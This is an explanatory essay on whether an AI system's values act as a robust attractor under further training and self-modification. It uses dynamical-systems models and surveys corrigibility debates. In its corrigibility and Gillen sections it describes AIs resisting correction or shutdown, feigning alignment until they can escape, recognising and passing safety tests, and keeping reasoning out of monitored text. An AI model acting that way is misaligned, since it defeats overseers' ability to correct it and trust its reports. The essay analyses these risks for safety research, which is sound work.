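# Are an AI system's values a robust attractor or a riddled basin under further training and self-modification?

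## Attractors, basins and the ways an AI system can be changed

An AI system's values are the dispositions that determine what it does when it has several options, such as whether it deceives a user to finish a task or whether it lets people switch it off. Developers shape these dispositions in training and keep changing the system afterwards. Suppose a company has built a language model that is nearly aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developers intend in all but a few unusual situations. Over the next two years, the company makes about a thousand changes to it. The company fine-tunes the model (trains it further on smaller datasets), rewrites its standing instructions, gives it a memory, lets it write its own tools, and finally has it help design its replacement. Where do the values end up, and would a model that differed at the start by a rounding error in one weight have ended up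 in the same place?

The question has roughly three possible answers. Good values may be a robust attractor, so that a system that starts close enough to them moves back towards them. They may be stable only in a thin region, or not at all, in which case successive changes carry the system away. Or they may sit in a riddled basin, where some starting points lead back to good values but others, scattered among them at every scale, lead elsewhere. The vocabulary comes from dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what happens when a rule is applied repeatedly to its own output. No published study appears to have measured which answer holds for the values of a real AI system. Most of the argument is inference from related results, so it depends heavily on how these terms are defined.

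### States and update maps

The state of a system is everything about it that a modification can change. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, break an agent (a language model that acts over many steps, usually with tools) into four parts: the underlying model, its context of prompts and memory, its tools, and the architecture that connects them. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, use nearly the same list and write a single change as

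θ(t+1) = f(θ(t), τ(t), r(t)).

Here θ(t) is the state after t changes, τ(t) is the record of what the agent saw and did, r(t) is the feedback it received, and f is the update map, which turns one state into the next. Lin and colleagues use "self-evolving" only for agents that steer their own changes towards better performance, which excludes a memory that merely logs every conversation. Such a log matters for what happens to a system's values too, because it changes what the system does next.

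The most familiar update map is developer training. In its simplest form, each step is θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)), where the loss L measures the model's error on some data, the gradient ∇L points in the direction that increases this error fastest, and η sets the step size. The state θ is a list of up to billions of numbers, so two models can be a distance ε apart.

Edits to prompts and memory don't change the weights. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) gives several examples, including ExpeL, which extracts reusable lessons from past attempts, and Voyager, which builds a library of executable skills. Lin and colleagues stress that such edits are discrete and reversible, whereas nobody can precisely undo a change to the weights. (A developer can reload a saved copy, but that discards everything learned since.) Text also has no natural measure of how small a change is. Swapping "always" for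 "never" in an instruction changes one word and possibly everything the system does. The concepts of neighbourhood and volume therefore apply to prompts only by analogy, unless someone first chooses a distance between texts and defends the choice.

The strangest case is an agent that designs its own successor. Gödel Agent, a research system, rewrites its own code, including the code that governs the rewriting. In the notation above, part of f is now inside θ. If such an agent changes how it judges candidate successors, it changes the rule for every later generation. In 2025, Gao and colleagues still described full autonomy of this kind as an aspiration, with most systems partway there.

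Real systems mix these maps. For example, some models generate and score their own training examples, so the developer's training procedure depends on the model's judgement. It is still useful to distinguish the maps, because a system could be drawn back to its values under one and drift away from them under another. The claim that a system's values are an attractor is therefore incomplete without a specified map.

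### Attractors, good and bad

An attractor is a set of states that trajectories starting elsewhere approach and then stay near. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting states whose trajectories end there. Aguirre, Viana and Sanjuán (2009), in *Fractal structures in nonlinear dynamics*, give a stricter textbook definition: a trajectory that starts in the set remains in it, the set attracts every point of some open neighbourhood, no smaller set does both, and small nudges away from the set stay small. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, thought definitions of this sort too narrow. He required only that the basin have positive volume, so that a randomly chosen start has some chance of ending at the attractor, and that no part of the attractor be superfluous. A riddled basin contains no open neighbourhood, so an attractor with such a basin can meet Milnor's definition but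 not the textbook one.

Two of Milnor's examples show that stability and attraction are separate properties. In the first, a rule on the plane fixes every point on a series of concentric circles whose radii shrink to zero at the origin, and pushes the points between the circles slightly outwards. The origin is stable, because a point that starts near it can't get past the next circle out, but it attracts no other points. In the second, points move round a circle by the rule θ → θ + 1 − cos θ, which carries every point forwards except θ = 0. Every trajectory converges to zero, but zero is not stable, because a point just past it has to travel the whole way round the circle to get back.

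Both have plausible counterparts in AI systems. A model whose values stay where the last change left them resembles the origin surrounded by circular orbits, because nothing corrects a deviation and the next one adds to it. A model of the other kind would eventually recover its values, but only after passing through states in which nobody would want to deploy it.

A value-stable configuration is a state, or a set of states, whose values stay within a stated tolerance under the update map. *SAHOO* (2026), a framework for safeguarding AI systems that improve themselves, similarly requires an index of goal drift to stay below a threshold through every improvement cycle. The definition applies whether or not the values are good, so a system that has settled into flattering its users and continues to do so through a thousand updates is value-stable.

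Ordinary training and text generation can produce bad attractors. Lin and colleagues point out that when a model trains on data it generated itself, a corrupted training signal can permanently alter its behaviour, because later rounds of training reinforce the corruption. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) describes another case, in which language models sometimes fall into repeating a phrase. Each repetition makes the next more likely, up to a limit, so the attractor strengthens as the model repeats itself. This happens during text generation, with no change to the model's weights. A wide basin is therefore desirable only if it surrounds the right values, because a wide basin around the wrong ones would keep small corrections from lasting.

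### Three shapes of basin

Suppose each point on a sheet of paper represents a possible starting state of an AI system. A point is blue if a system that starts there ends with good values after all its updates, and orange otherwise.

With a smooth boundary, a single line separates the colours. A start well inside the blue is safe, and anyone unsure about a start near the line can measure it more carefully. With a fractal boundary, the colours interleave in thin bands, and magnifying those bands shows more bands inside them. The boundary still covers no area, so almost every blue point has a disc around it that is entirely blue, though the disc may be very small.

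In a riddled basin, the blue covers a positive fraction of the paper, but every disc around every blue point, however small, contains some area of orange. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (Ly and Gong, 2025) states that a basin β(A) is riddled if, for every state θ in β(A) and every radius δ > 0, the ball of radius δ around θ contains a positive volume of states outside β(A). If the orange is riddled with blue in the same way, the two basins are intermingled.

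The same system can have a smooth or a fractal basin boundary under different conditions. Farid simulates a forced oscillator that can come to rest in either of two wells. Under weak forcing, a smooth curve separates the starting points that lead to one well from those that lead to the other. When the forcing is two and a half times as strong, the boundary becomes fractal. He also describes a ship rolling in beam seas. As the waves grow, fractal fingers of starting points that lead to capsizing extend into the safe basin, well before the upright position stops being an attractor. An engineer who checked only that the upright position was still stable would miss this danger, and checking only that a model's values are stable could miss a similar one.

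McDonald, Grebogi and colleagues (1985) argued that fractal boundaries between basins should be common in typical dynamical systems. Riddling has stricter requirements, usually a symmetry together with a particular kind of instability. Aguirre and colleagues recall that when mathematicians described riddling in 1992, the idea met with suspicion because it meant that a fully deterministic system could be unpredictable in practice.

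### The uncertainty exponent

Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983) introduced a number that captures how much careful measurement helps. The recipe is simple. Choose a starting state at random, choose a second within a distance ε of it, run both forwards under the same rule, and record whether they end in different basins. Repeat many times. The fraction of pairs that part company is f(ε), and for small ε it usually follows a power law,

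f(ε) ~ ε^φ,

where φ is the uncertainty exponent. For a smooth boundary φ equals 1. A fractal boundary gives something between 0 and 1, and a riddled basin typically gives a value near 0. In a space of N dimensions the boundary has dimension N − φ, so a small φ belongs to a boundary that nearly fills the space.

To halve f(ε), one has to shrink ε by a factor of 2^(1/φ). When φ = 1, that factor is 2, so doubling the precision halves the uncertainty. When φ = 0.5, it is 4. Ly and Gong trained a very small neural network from many nearby starting points and measured φ at about 0.08, which makes the factor 2^12.5, or about 5,800.

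| φ | Share of f(ε) left after halving ε | Gain in precision needed to halve f(ε) | Gain needed to cut f(ε) tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 4 | 100 |
| 0.18 | 88% | about 50 | about 400,000 |
| 0.08 | 95% | about 5,800 | about 3 trillion |

The value 0.18 in the table is for a model of coupled neurons in *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons* (2025), whose basins have a fractal boundary but are not claimed to be riddled. Aguirre and colleagues report a more extreme case, an oscillator in a two-dimensional space whose boundary has dimension 1.98. This gives φ ≈ 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, lower than Ly and Gong's figure, yet the boundary is still an ordinary fractal with no area. *Periodic-orbit analysis and scaling laws of intermingled basins of attraction* (2009) treats the exponent of a riddled basin as small but not necessarily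 zero. A near-zero φ is therefore expected if a basin is riddled, but is weak evidence of riddling on its own. Establishing riddling also requires showing that typical points have no safe disc around them, which a finite experiment can only make more or less plausible.

The exponent φ also doesn't measure how large a basin is. *Basin entropy* (2016) compares four systems in which each basin takes up exactly half of the space. Two have smooth boundaries, with an exponent of 1, and two are riddled, with an exponent of 0. Sampling starting points at random would give the same fifty-fifty split in all four. Basins with the same exponent can also have very different levels of f(ε). If f(ε) stays flat at one in a million, the basin may well be riddled, but an engineer may not much care. If it stays flat near one half, controlling the starting point more tightly barely helps. Anyone making a claim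 about values would have to report both the level and the slope of f(ε).

### A safe region is not a basin of attraction

AI safety research also uses the word "basin" in a different sense. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) took four open language models, pushed their weights in random directions by increasing amounts, and at each point asked the altered model to help with harmful requests. The models kept refusing near their original weights, but past a certain distance refusals fell sharply, almost in a single step. Peng, Chen and colleagues called the inner region a "safety basin". *AsFT* (2025) later defined it formally as the set of perturbations, within stated bounds, at which a harm score stays below a threshold. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a related definition, which averages the safety score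 over random noise in the weights.

All of these score the altered model's current behavior, without training it further to see how it changes. "Safe region" is therefore a better name than "basin" for what they measure. The safe region is the set of θ at which a harm score S(θ) is low enough. A basin of attraction depends on where each starting point ends up after many more updates, so finding it requires applying the update map repeatedly before scoring the result.

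A toy example shows how much a safe region and its basin can differ. Let a single number x stand for the system's state, and call the system safe when x lies between −1 and 1. If each update adds 0.01 to x, a system that starts at 0 passes every test for a hundred updates and then leaves the safe region for good. No system stays in the region, wherever it starts. Now suppose the safe region is ten times narrower, from −0.1 to 0.1, and each update multiplies x by 0.9. A system that starts at 1 is unsafe at first, but after 22 updates it is inside the safe region, and it stays there. The same eventually happens from any starting point, so the basin is the whole line even though the safe region is narrow.

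*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to worry that actual fine-tuning is closer to the drifting toy. In the paper's model, safety depends on a small number of sensitive directions among a vast number of weights. A random push hardly touches those directions, and its expected damage is inversely proportional to the number of weights, which fits the flat interior that Peng and colleagues found with random pushes. Fine-tuning is not random, and although its first steps may avoid the sensitive directions, the curvature of the new task's loss can bend the path into them. Under the paper's assumptions, the loss of alignment then grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time in the early phase, so training for twice as long multiplies the guaranteed minimum by sixteen. The proof starts from an idealised model that is already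 perfectly aligned. It describes how a trajectory leaves the neighbourhood of that model but not where it ends, so it cannot by itself decide between a thin basin and a riddled one.

A wider basin still offers some protection. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape* derives a bound on how much safety can degrade as a function of how far fine-tuning moves the weights, and the bound is stronger when the basin is wider. A thousand updates of equal length move the weights a thousand times as far as one update if they all point the same way, and about 32 times as far if their directions are independent and random. In both cases the weights eventually move too far for the bound to be useful, unless there is a restoring force, meaning some part of the update map that reduces existing deviations. Human oversight might supply such a force, especially if the system is corrigible and helps people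 to correct it.

The effect of fine-tuning can also depend on the data. Peng and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmful examples moved models out of the safe region, while a mixture of harmful and safe examples could keep them inside. Like most of the evidence, that result comes from a single round of training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) notes that most defences for safe fine-tuning target one step rather than a long sequence.

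### Limits of the dynamical picture

Strictly speaking, an attractor belongs to a fixed rule that runs forever, but training ends, and its rule changes along the way. Each step uses a different random batch of data, and the data and step size change as training proceeds. In Farid's terms, the map is random and non-autonomous, meaning that the rule depends on time. Mathematicians have defined attractors for such systems, but the attracting set generally moves as the outside influences change. If developers retrain a model every few months to meet market demand, the values it returns to may also change.

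Some states are metastable, meaning they hold a trajectory for a very long time without being attractors. Values that survive a thousand updates might be permanent or might be slowly disappearing, and no record of those updates can show which.

Random noise can push a system out of a basin that it would otherwise never leave. The typical time to escape grows exponentially with the ratio of the barrier's height to the strength of the noise, so doubling that ratio from 5 to 10 makes the wait roughly 150 times longer. Under noise, a system therefore has only some probability of staying in its basin, and that probability falls over time.

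Noise also blurs fine structure. Aguirre and colleagues cite work in which a small amount of noise destroyed an especially intricate kind of fractal boundary shared by three or more basins. Computers limit resolution too, because they cannot distinguish sets of weights that differ by less than the last stored digit, and the processors that train large models add small errors that vary from run to run. Riddling "at every scale" is thus a property of the idealised equations. In a real model, an experimenter could only see that f(ε) hardly falls as ε shrinks, down to the last stored digit or the level of the noise.

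The dynamical-systems picture fits even less well when an agent designs its successor, because the update rule then changes along with the state. We can treat the rule as part of the state and get a fixed map on a larger space, but that space must also include the people who approve the changes and the world that supplies the feedback, and nobody can write down that map.

The question is probably better asked in a finite form, with a set number of updates, a set procedure for choosing them and a set tolerance for changes in the values. We can then compare pairs of models that start close together and receive the same updates. If good values are a broad attractor, both models should move back towards them, and the gap between their values should close. If good values are not an attractor, both models should drift outside the tolerance as the updates accumulate, usually in much the same direction.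 If the basin is riddled, some pairs would split, with one model keeping its values and the other losing them, and starting the models closer together would hardly reduce the number of splits.

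## The case that aligned values are a broad attractor

People who expect good values to be a broad attractor mostly think the AI system can move itself toward those values by helping its overseers find and remove its errors. They mostly don't expect ordinary training to have this effect. The argument goes back to Paul Christiano's blog post *Corrigibility* (2017), which he described as rambling and informal but which is still the usual starting point for both sides.

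Christiano uses "corrigible" broadly, to describe an agent that lets people switch it off, helps them check whether they built the right system, keeps them informed about what it is doing, and tries to make sure that later systems behave the same way. He claims that a sufficiently corrigible agent will tend to become more corrigible over time. If so, developers don't have to get an agent's values exactly right at first, only close enough that the remaining errors can be corrected later.

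### Preserving errors and removing them

An AI that designs its own successor will generally prefer one that shares its goals, since a successor with other goals would pursue those instead. If its goals are a slightly distorted version of what its overseers want, it will pass the distortion on, and any copying mistakes will add to it. A corrigible agent would instead prefer a successor that shares the overseers' preferences, even where its own understanding of them is wrong. A rough understanding is enough for it to work out that the overseers would want that understanding improved. Corrigible agents that start with a range of slightly wrong preferences should therefore converge.

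The two kinds of agent follow different update maps:

Preserving: v(t+1) = v(t) + ξ(t)

Correcting: v(t+1) = v(t) + k(o − v(t)) + ξ(t)

Here v(t) is the agent's values after t updates, treated as a point in some space, and o is what the overseers want. The copying error is ξ(t), and each update closes a share k of the remaining gap, where k is between 0 and 1.

Without copying errors, the preserving rule leaves every v exactly where it is. Every value system is then a fixed point, including the terrible ones, and none of them attracts anything. Under the correcting rule only o is fixed, and the term k(o − v(t)) is the restoring force. Copying errors make the difference larger. If they are independent and random, a preserving agent's values keep wandering further from where they started. With k = 0.2, the correcting agent's gap levels off at about 1.7 times the size of a single error, however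 many updates follow. (Formal work on "tiling" agents, which try to keep their values through each rewrite, concerns the preserving rule.)

Christiano's candidate for an agent that would follow the correcting rule is an act-based agent, which chooses each action by what its overseer would want in the short term and has no long-run goal of its own to protect. It turns off when the overseer presses the button because the overseer prefers that. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal-directed system will protect its goals from modification. He allowed an exception for systems whose goals are partly about their own goals, but treated it as a curiosity. Christiano expects that exception to be the normal case, because overseers care whether their AI resists modification.

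Christiano thinks the agent doesn't need a very accurate model of people for this. It has to predict that they want the off button to work and don't want to be lied to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, objected that such judgements look easy only from a human point of view. Christiano replied that recognising whether a plan misleads someone is much easier than inventing the plan, so an agent clever enough to deceive should also be able to predict the overseer's objection. He also expects a more capable agent to predict its overseer better.

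None of this applies to an agent that accepts correction only because doing so serves long-term goals it happens to share with its overseer. If those goals diverge even slightly, the two become adversaries and the agent has a reason to resist correction. In the notation above, k would fall to zero or below as soon as the goals diverged, which is when the overseer needs it to be positive.

Christiano compares a chain of corrigible systems to people walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam, because a stumble to one side tends to correct itself. He concedes that some small changes to a mind would still make it lose its corrigibility, and says the task is to design agents so that the likely changes are ones they can recover from. He also concedes that an agent that has learned corrigibility from examples could fail on unfamiliar inputs, and suggests addressing this with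 adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke failures). Jeremy Gillen disputes the whole picture in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025).

### How much error correction can absorb

The size of the neighbourhood depends on how quickly correction breaks down as errors grow. Let e be the size of the gap between a system's values and those its overseers want, and let each update change it to

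e′ = 0.8e + 0.4e².

The 0.8 means correction removes a fifth of the error. The squared term represents self-reinforcing errors, because a system with larger errors may be worse at noticing them or less willing to report them. The coefficients are illustrative, and nobody appears to have estimated them for a real model.

At e = 0.5 the two effects cancel, since 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.5. A system that starts at 0.4 falls to about 0.18 after ten updates and 0.03 after twenty, while one that starts at 0.6 passes 1 on the seventh update and reaches about 2.8 on the tenth. The basin of good values is everything below 0.5. Its boundary is a single point, so the uncertainty exponent φ is 1, as for any smooth boundary.

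Real updates also introduce new errors. Fine-tuning a model to write better code, for example, might shift its values slightly every time. If each update adds a constant amount c, the rule becomes e′ = 0.8e + 0.4e² + c. Setting e′ = e and solving the quadratic gives

e = 0.25(1 ± √(1 − 40c)).

The smaller solution is the resting point, where the system settles, and the larger is the tipping point, beyond which errors grow. The margin between them is the largest sudden error a settled system can recover from.

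| New error per update (c) | Resting point | Tipping point | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 0.024 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

A steady source of error therefore keeps the system from ever becoming fully aligned, which may be tolerable, and also makes it easier to push out of the basin. Increasing c from 0 to 0.02 removes a little over half of the margin, and increasing it to 0.025 removes the rest. Above 0.025 there is no resting point, so even a system that starts perfectly aligned eventually loses its alignment.

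That loss can be slow enough to miss. With c = 0.03 and a start at e = 0, the error rises quickly at first and then almost stalls. Between updates 15 and 35 it grows by only 0.005 or 0.006 per update, so an observer might conclude that the system was settling down. But the error passes 0.5 on update 52 and 1 on update 59.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

In *0. CAST* (2024), short for "corrigibility as singular target", Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes that developers aim for corrigibility and nothing else. He thinks obedience, caution, transparency and a willingness to be shut down all follow from this one fairly simple property, and that a model could learn to imitate it with existing methods, at least in familiar settings.

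The argument for making corrigibility an AI's only goal is that other goals can give it a reason to resist shutdown. An AI that also wants to cure cancer, for example, can't do so while it is off. Harms argues that corrigibility is almost the only useful goal that doesn't give an AI a reason to protect it from change. An AI with nearly the right moral values might defend the part that is wrong, whereas an AI that is nearly corrigible should help its developers make it more so. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in October 2025, he said that an agent that is 90% corrigible would want to help fix the other 10%.

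Unlike Christiano, Harms doubts that training a system to satisfy people's local preferences will make it corrigible, so he thinks developers have to understand corrigibility and train for it deliberately. Most of the restoring force then comes from the developers, who repeatedly look for flaws and train against them, while the AI cooperates and reports what they have missed. k therefore depends partly on the developers. A flaw that neither they nor the AI detects will not be corrected, however willing the AI is to cooperate.

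The kind of error may also matter more than its size. A corrigible AI has to understand that it may be misaligned, and Harms worries that a flawed one could use that understanding to deceive its developers. If 1% of its motivation were a drive towards something strange, it might realise that developers would remove that drive if it cooperated honestly, and so pretend to be aligned until it could escape. This flaw would be a very small e in the toy model, which would predict a full recovery.

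Harms says that corrigibility may also be "anti-natural", meaning that AIs which start out almost corrigible could learn to be less so. He doesn't know whether this pressure or the pull toward corrigibility would be stronger. In the interview he suggested training models purely for corrigibility to measure the pressure away from it, and said that his proposal had led to essentially no empirical work. He has since added notes to the proposal saying that his attempt to define corrigibility mathematically failed catastrophically and that he had found a critical flaw in the attractor-basin metaphor. He still considers corrigibility a better target than the alternatives, though he would much prefer that the world stopped building more capable systems for now.

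Even if the basin is as wide as Harms hopes, an AI in it would converge on obedience to whoever is in charge. Its values would be stable, but whether that is good depends on the operator, since a perfectly corrigible AI would help a malicious one build a bioweapon.

### Value learners and the pull of self-interest

Another route to self-correction is value learning, in which an AI aims to act on human values but is uncertain what they are. It starts with prior beliefs about human values and updates those beliefs as it gets evidence. If the priors aren't badly wrong, it should converge on the right values. It would fail to do so if it initially gave those values zero probability, because no evidence could raise that probability. It would also fail if it mistook people's errors for their preferences, because more data would only make it more confident in the wrong conclusion.

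Roger Dearnaley's *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* (2024) extends the argument to AIs that were not designed as value learners. He argues that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the need for value learning for itself. The people who built it are fallible, so its goals may contain mistakes, and they would want its goals to match theirs. A mismatch is therefore a design flaw, like a fault in any other manufactured object. The AI must also put what people want ahead of what it wants. Dearnaley thinks this target is simple enough that developers would miss it only if they made a serious blunder.

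The follow-up, *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* (2024), sets three conditions. First, the AI must be willing to change U, his name for whatever it uses to rank outcomes, and must stay willing after each change until no significant mismatch remains. Second, the process of changing U must aim at what humans want. Third, the changes must make net progress without taking the AI out of the basin. The third condition requires a minimum level of ability, because the AI and its developers must together be able to work out human values and engineer an AI to fit them, which is a hard research project.

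The first condition raises a puzzle when an AI considers replacing its ranking U with a new ranking U′. The change is always a loss by the standard of U, since an AI using U′ will sometimes choose things that U ranks lower, and always a gain by the standard of U′. Both results are predictable, so neither is evidence about which ranking is closer to human values. Dearnaley thinks a capable agent would see this and rely on outside evidence about what people want. A less capable one might simply follow U and refuse the change, which amounts to the preserving rule.

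Dearnaley places part of the basin's border on a line from full alignment to the degree of self-interest that evolution gives living things. Close to alignment, an AI that noticed some selfishness in itself would accept that this was a flaw, perhaps one learned from human writing, and let its developers remove it. An AI as selfish as a person might follow the same reasoning and not care. Between them is a saddle point, at e = 0.5 in the toy model, where the pulls toward and away from alignment balance and any small push in either direction grows. Dearnaley argues that this point must lie at more than a small amount of self-interest, because an AI would need a fair amount to persist in what it knows is a mistake. But he also thinks that a language model trained on human text could easily start on the wrong side, and that asking the model wouldn't reliably show which side it was on if it might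 lie.

Commenters on both posts criticized the same weak point. One commenter on the first post replied that knowing what people want is different from wanting it. Another argued that Dearnaley uses "purpose" in two senses, the reason someone made a thing and the objective the thing pursues, and never shows why an AI that noticed the difference would side with its makers. The objection seems right, because the second condition already assumes an AI that cares about what humans want, and producing one is most of the alignment problem. But Dearnaley's argument gives a reason to think that an AI which cares enough could repair the rest.

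His own evidence shows how hard it is to tell whether a model is in the basin. In the first post, he asked GPT-4, then a leading language model, whether people would want an AI to correct goals that differed from theirs. It said they would and listed ways to do so, and he concluded that it was already in the basin. Two weeks later, after questioning it on the individual steps, he wrote that it was close but perhaps not quite in. He based both judgments on what the model said about alignment, which is weak evidence of what it would do if someone tried to change its goals.

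### The overseers' own errors

In all these arguments, an error is a departure from what the overseers want. Wei Dai (2022) objects in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* that the overseers may be wrong too. They may give too much weight to the ideology of their time, have no interest in arguments against their moral beliefs, or admire people for being certain. They may also make innocent mistakes in unfamiliar situations, such as when they decide which changes to make to their own minds or how to treat messages that an AI has optimised to persuade them.

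Let w be the values the overseers would hold if they had corrected all such mistakes. The correcting rule takes the AI's values to o, so even when it works perfectly, it leaves an error of o − w. The AI's values can reach w only if the overseers' own values move towards it. Safety then needs a second basin, around correct human values, for the people and the AI treated as one system. Dai adds that if this second basin exists and is broad, it should also correct an AI that tried to learn human values directly and got them slightly wrong, in which case corrigibility loses much of its special advantage.

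Checking the AI against its overseers would not reveal the problem. If the overseers' values drift by a fixed amount at every update and the AI closes a fifth of the gap each time, the gap settles at five times that amount. It looks small and steady while both the AI and its overseers move away from w.

One commenter on Dai's post rejected the objection. In a chain of corrigible systems, the commenter argued, every successor tries to work out what the same overseers want, so one system's misreading need not carry over to the next. The commenter added that a sufficiently capable AI could tell people's deeper preferences from their shallow ones, and that it would be strange if every generation made the same mistake. This is a good answer to errors that the AIs introduce, but it is less convincing about errors in the overseers, because every successor consults the same people and inherits their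 bias unless it can recognize that bias and correct for it.

The commenter davidad argued that mistaken values are tolerable as long as they don't become permanent, and read Christiano as saying that corrigibility guards against this. An AI that learns values directly might lock in its best guess, while a corrigible one leaves room for people to change their minds. Dai disagreed, arguing that people who don't want to hear counterarguments can lock in their mistakes with a corrigible AI's help. With a value-learning AI, he added, someone could at least inspect what it had learned and perhaps notice the problem.

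Values may also have more than one possible endpoint. Another participant imagined a long series of steps, each of which seemed reasonable to the people alive at the time, leading to several different stable futures, some of them appalling by present standards. Someone else doubted that "true values" means anything unless careful moral reflection reliably leads people to the same conclusions, and proposed testing this by surveying people's moral views, holding retreats for moral reflection, and seeing whether their conclusions converge or merely follow from their starting views. On the same difficulty, Dearnaley argues that if there are two similar versions of full alignment, an AI far from both can improve by moving towards either, and only has to choose when it gets close.

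The most hopeful reply to Dai came from the alignment researcher Abram Demski, who guessed that the basin is broad if people are careful in the right way. He suggested building a system that works out values roughly as humans do, using its current best idea of what a mistake is to look for mistakes in its own reasoning. He argued that general principles of learning are harder to get wrong than particular moral questions, and that a system can use good principles to find faults in those same principles. Such a system would stabilize if it removed mistakes faster than it made them, which is also the condition for errors to shrink in the toy model.

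Demski's basin is thick in some dimensions and very thin in others. It would not be riddled, because it would still contain a complete neighbourhood of good values, but we could not infer its thickness in other directions from its thickness in one. A system might recover from large errors about what people like to eat but not from a tiny error about what counts as a good argument. As in Springer and colleagues' model of fine-tuning, random testing would mostly miss the directions that matter. Dai asked how likely humanity was to be careful enough. He estimated that about three people were working full-time on how AI should handle questions of this kind, and called that estimate generous. He thought that unless this changed, things would go well only if the basin happened to be thick in every direction.

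## The case that the attractor is thin or absent

Christiano and Harms expect people and an AI system to correct the system's remaining errors together. Jeremy Gillen agrees that this works for errors that show up in tests. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, he argues that correction stalls once those errors are gone, and that the errors tests don't reveal are the most dangerous.

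Gillen's argument is narrower than the title suggests. He objects to plans that rely on trial and error to reach corrigibility in the first place, but not to Yudkowsky's original idea of corrigibility. In that version, designers build an agent that understands it may be flawed, and they have to get that one property right at the first attempt. The agent then lets them fix everything else by trial and error, but nothing restores the property if the agent loses it.

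### Faults that tests don't reveal

To correct a fault, someone has to notice it, understand its cause and design a fix. Gillen compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake. They will soon find the leaks, but they will never see what a storm does to the hull after ten years of rust, so they have to predict the damage from theory and strengthen the ship against it.

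Developers test an AI system while it controls little, has learned little since training and hasn't thought about improving itself. Its values come under serious pressure later, perhaps after it has helped run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself with the engineers' approval and thought hard about why it does what it does.

Gillen borrows his examples of hidden faults from human psychology. A person may have a desire they never notice because they can't realistically satisfy it. They may have good habits that last only until they ask whether they endorse them. Or they may behave well by imagining what a mentor would say, and stop doing this once they think they know more than the mentor. An AI with a similar fault could pass every test without any intent to deceive, and later become less corrigible because its thinking had improved.

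He thinks current training methods make this worse. The easiest way to get rid of bad behaviour is to train the model on examples of it. The behaviour goes away, but the developers can't tell whether they removed its cause or taught the model to pass the test.

A small extension of the earlier toy model shows why test results are so uninformative here. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system starts with a total error of 1, of which tests can detect 0.9, and each round of correction removes a fifth of the detectable part. After 20 rounds, the tests detect an error of only 0.01, while the total is 0.11. Now suppose that a quarter of the error each patch appears to remove is only hidden from the tests. The test results are the same in every round, but the total levels off at about 0.33 instead of 0.10. The restoring force acts only on the detectable error, so the rest stays in place until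 the system starts to reflect on or redesign itself.

Gillen doubts that a corrigible AI could report its own hidden faults, because for most of the important changes it, like the researchers, can only guess how it will think after something that hasn't happened yet.

### Objections and replies

One of the three counterarguments Gillen considers is that every fault developers find and fix improves the odds, even if some remain. He agrees but thinks the gains run out quickly, so the decision to proceed should depend on how much risk is left at that point. To estimate that risk, he lists design flaws that testing would miss and a later change would expose, and asks how surprising each would be. After doing this for several theories of how an advanced AI might work inside, he concludes that trial and error is nearly guaranteed to fail. He admits that someone listing flaws this way may include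 many far-fetched ones and fail to imagine real ones. The post gives only a few examples and asks readers to repeat the exercise with their own theories, so a reader who hasn't done so has little reason to share his confidence.

Developers could also take the system through each change slowly, looking for bad behaviour and training against it as they go. Gillen replies that by this stage the system would be a better researcher than any human. If it found it would rather not be corrigible, it could recognise the tests and pass them.

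The third hope is that developers can catch the problem by reading a model's written reasoning, but a desire the model hasn't yet discovered won't appear there. Language models also plan before they write each word, so a more capable one might weigh the consequences of writing a thought down. Gillen expects developers to see ambiguous warning signs, retrain until the signs disappear, and then give the new system more freedom.

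One commenter asked Gillen why there couldn't be a middle stage, in which the AI is starting to run into a problem and still wants to report it. Gillen conceded that there could be, but thought most such changes would be sudden, as when a person realises that they don't endorse a habit. The discussion then turned to loss of religious faith, which often happens in stages, with doubts long before the break. Gillen accepted this as a decent analogy, with the developers as the pastor who tries to catch the doubts in time. Accepting it weakens his case, because developers get some warning if the restoring force fades gradually.

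Another commenter asked whether the whole argument assumes that the model has no underlying corrigible motive. Gillen replied that this is closer to a conclusion than an assumption, because many different sets of motives would produce the same behaviour in training, and training doesn't determine which of them the model ends up with. If so, the probability that training leaves a serious fault matters more than how many events could expose one.

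Dearnaley, who defends the broad basin, used the ship analogy to support his own side. An engineer worried about rusty bolts can soak them in warm seawater, which produces ten years of corrosion in about a month, and then measure their strength. He argued that safety engineering has many such methods and that AI safety will too once it matures. This is a good reply if an AI has parts that can be tested separately. Gillen thinks language models don't, because their beliefs, habits and goals are mixed together, and he wants developers to switch to designs that keep these separate and visible.

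The two also disagreed about whether a value learner would remain correctable. Suppose its initial belief carries as much weight as one correction, and all corrections are equally informative. The first correction then moves the belief halfway to what the correction indicates, and the hundredth moves it about 1% of the way. This slowdown is harmless if the AI has converged on the right values, but dangerous if it has misread the evidence all along. Dearnaley answered that enough surprising corrections would make a good reasoner look for an explanation it had missed, and so start learning quickly again. Gillen wants an AI to stay correctable even if its designers make mistakes, which would include mistakes in how it learns from evidence.

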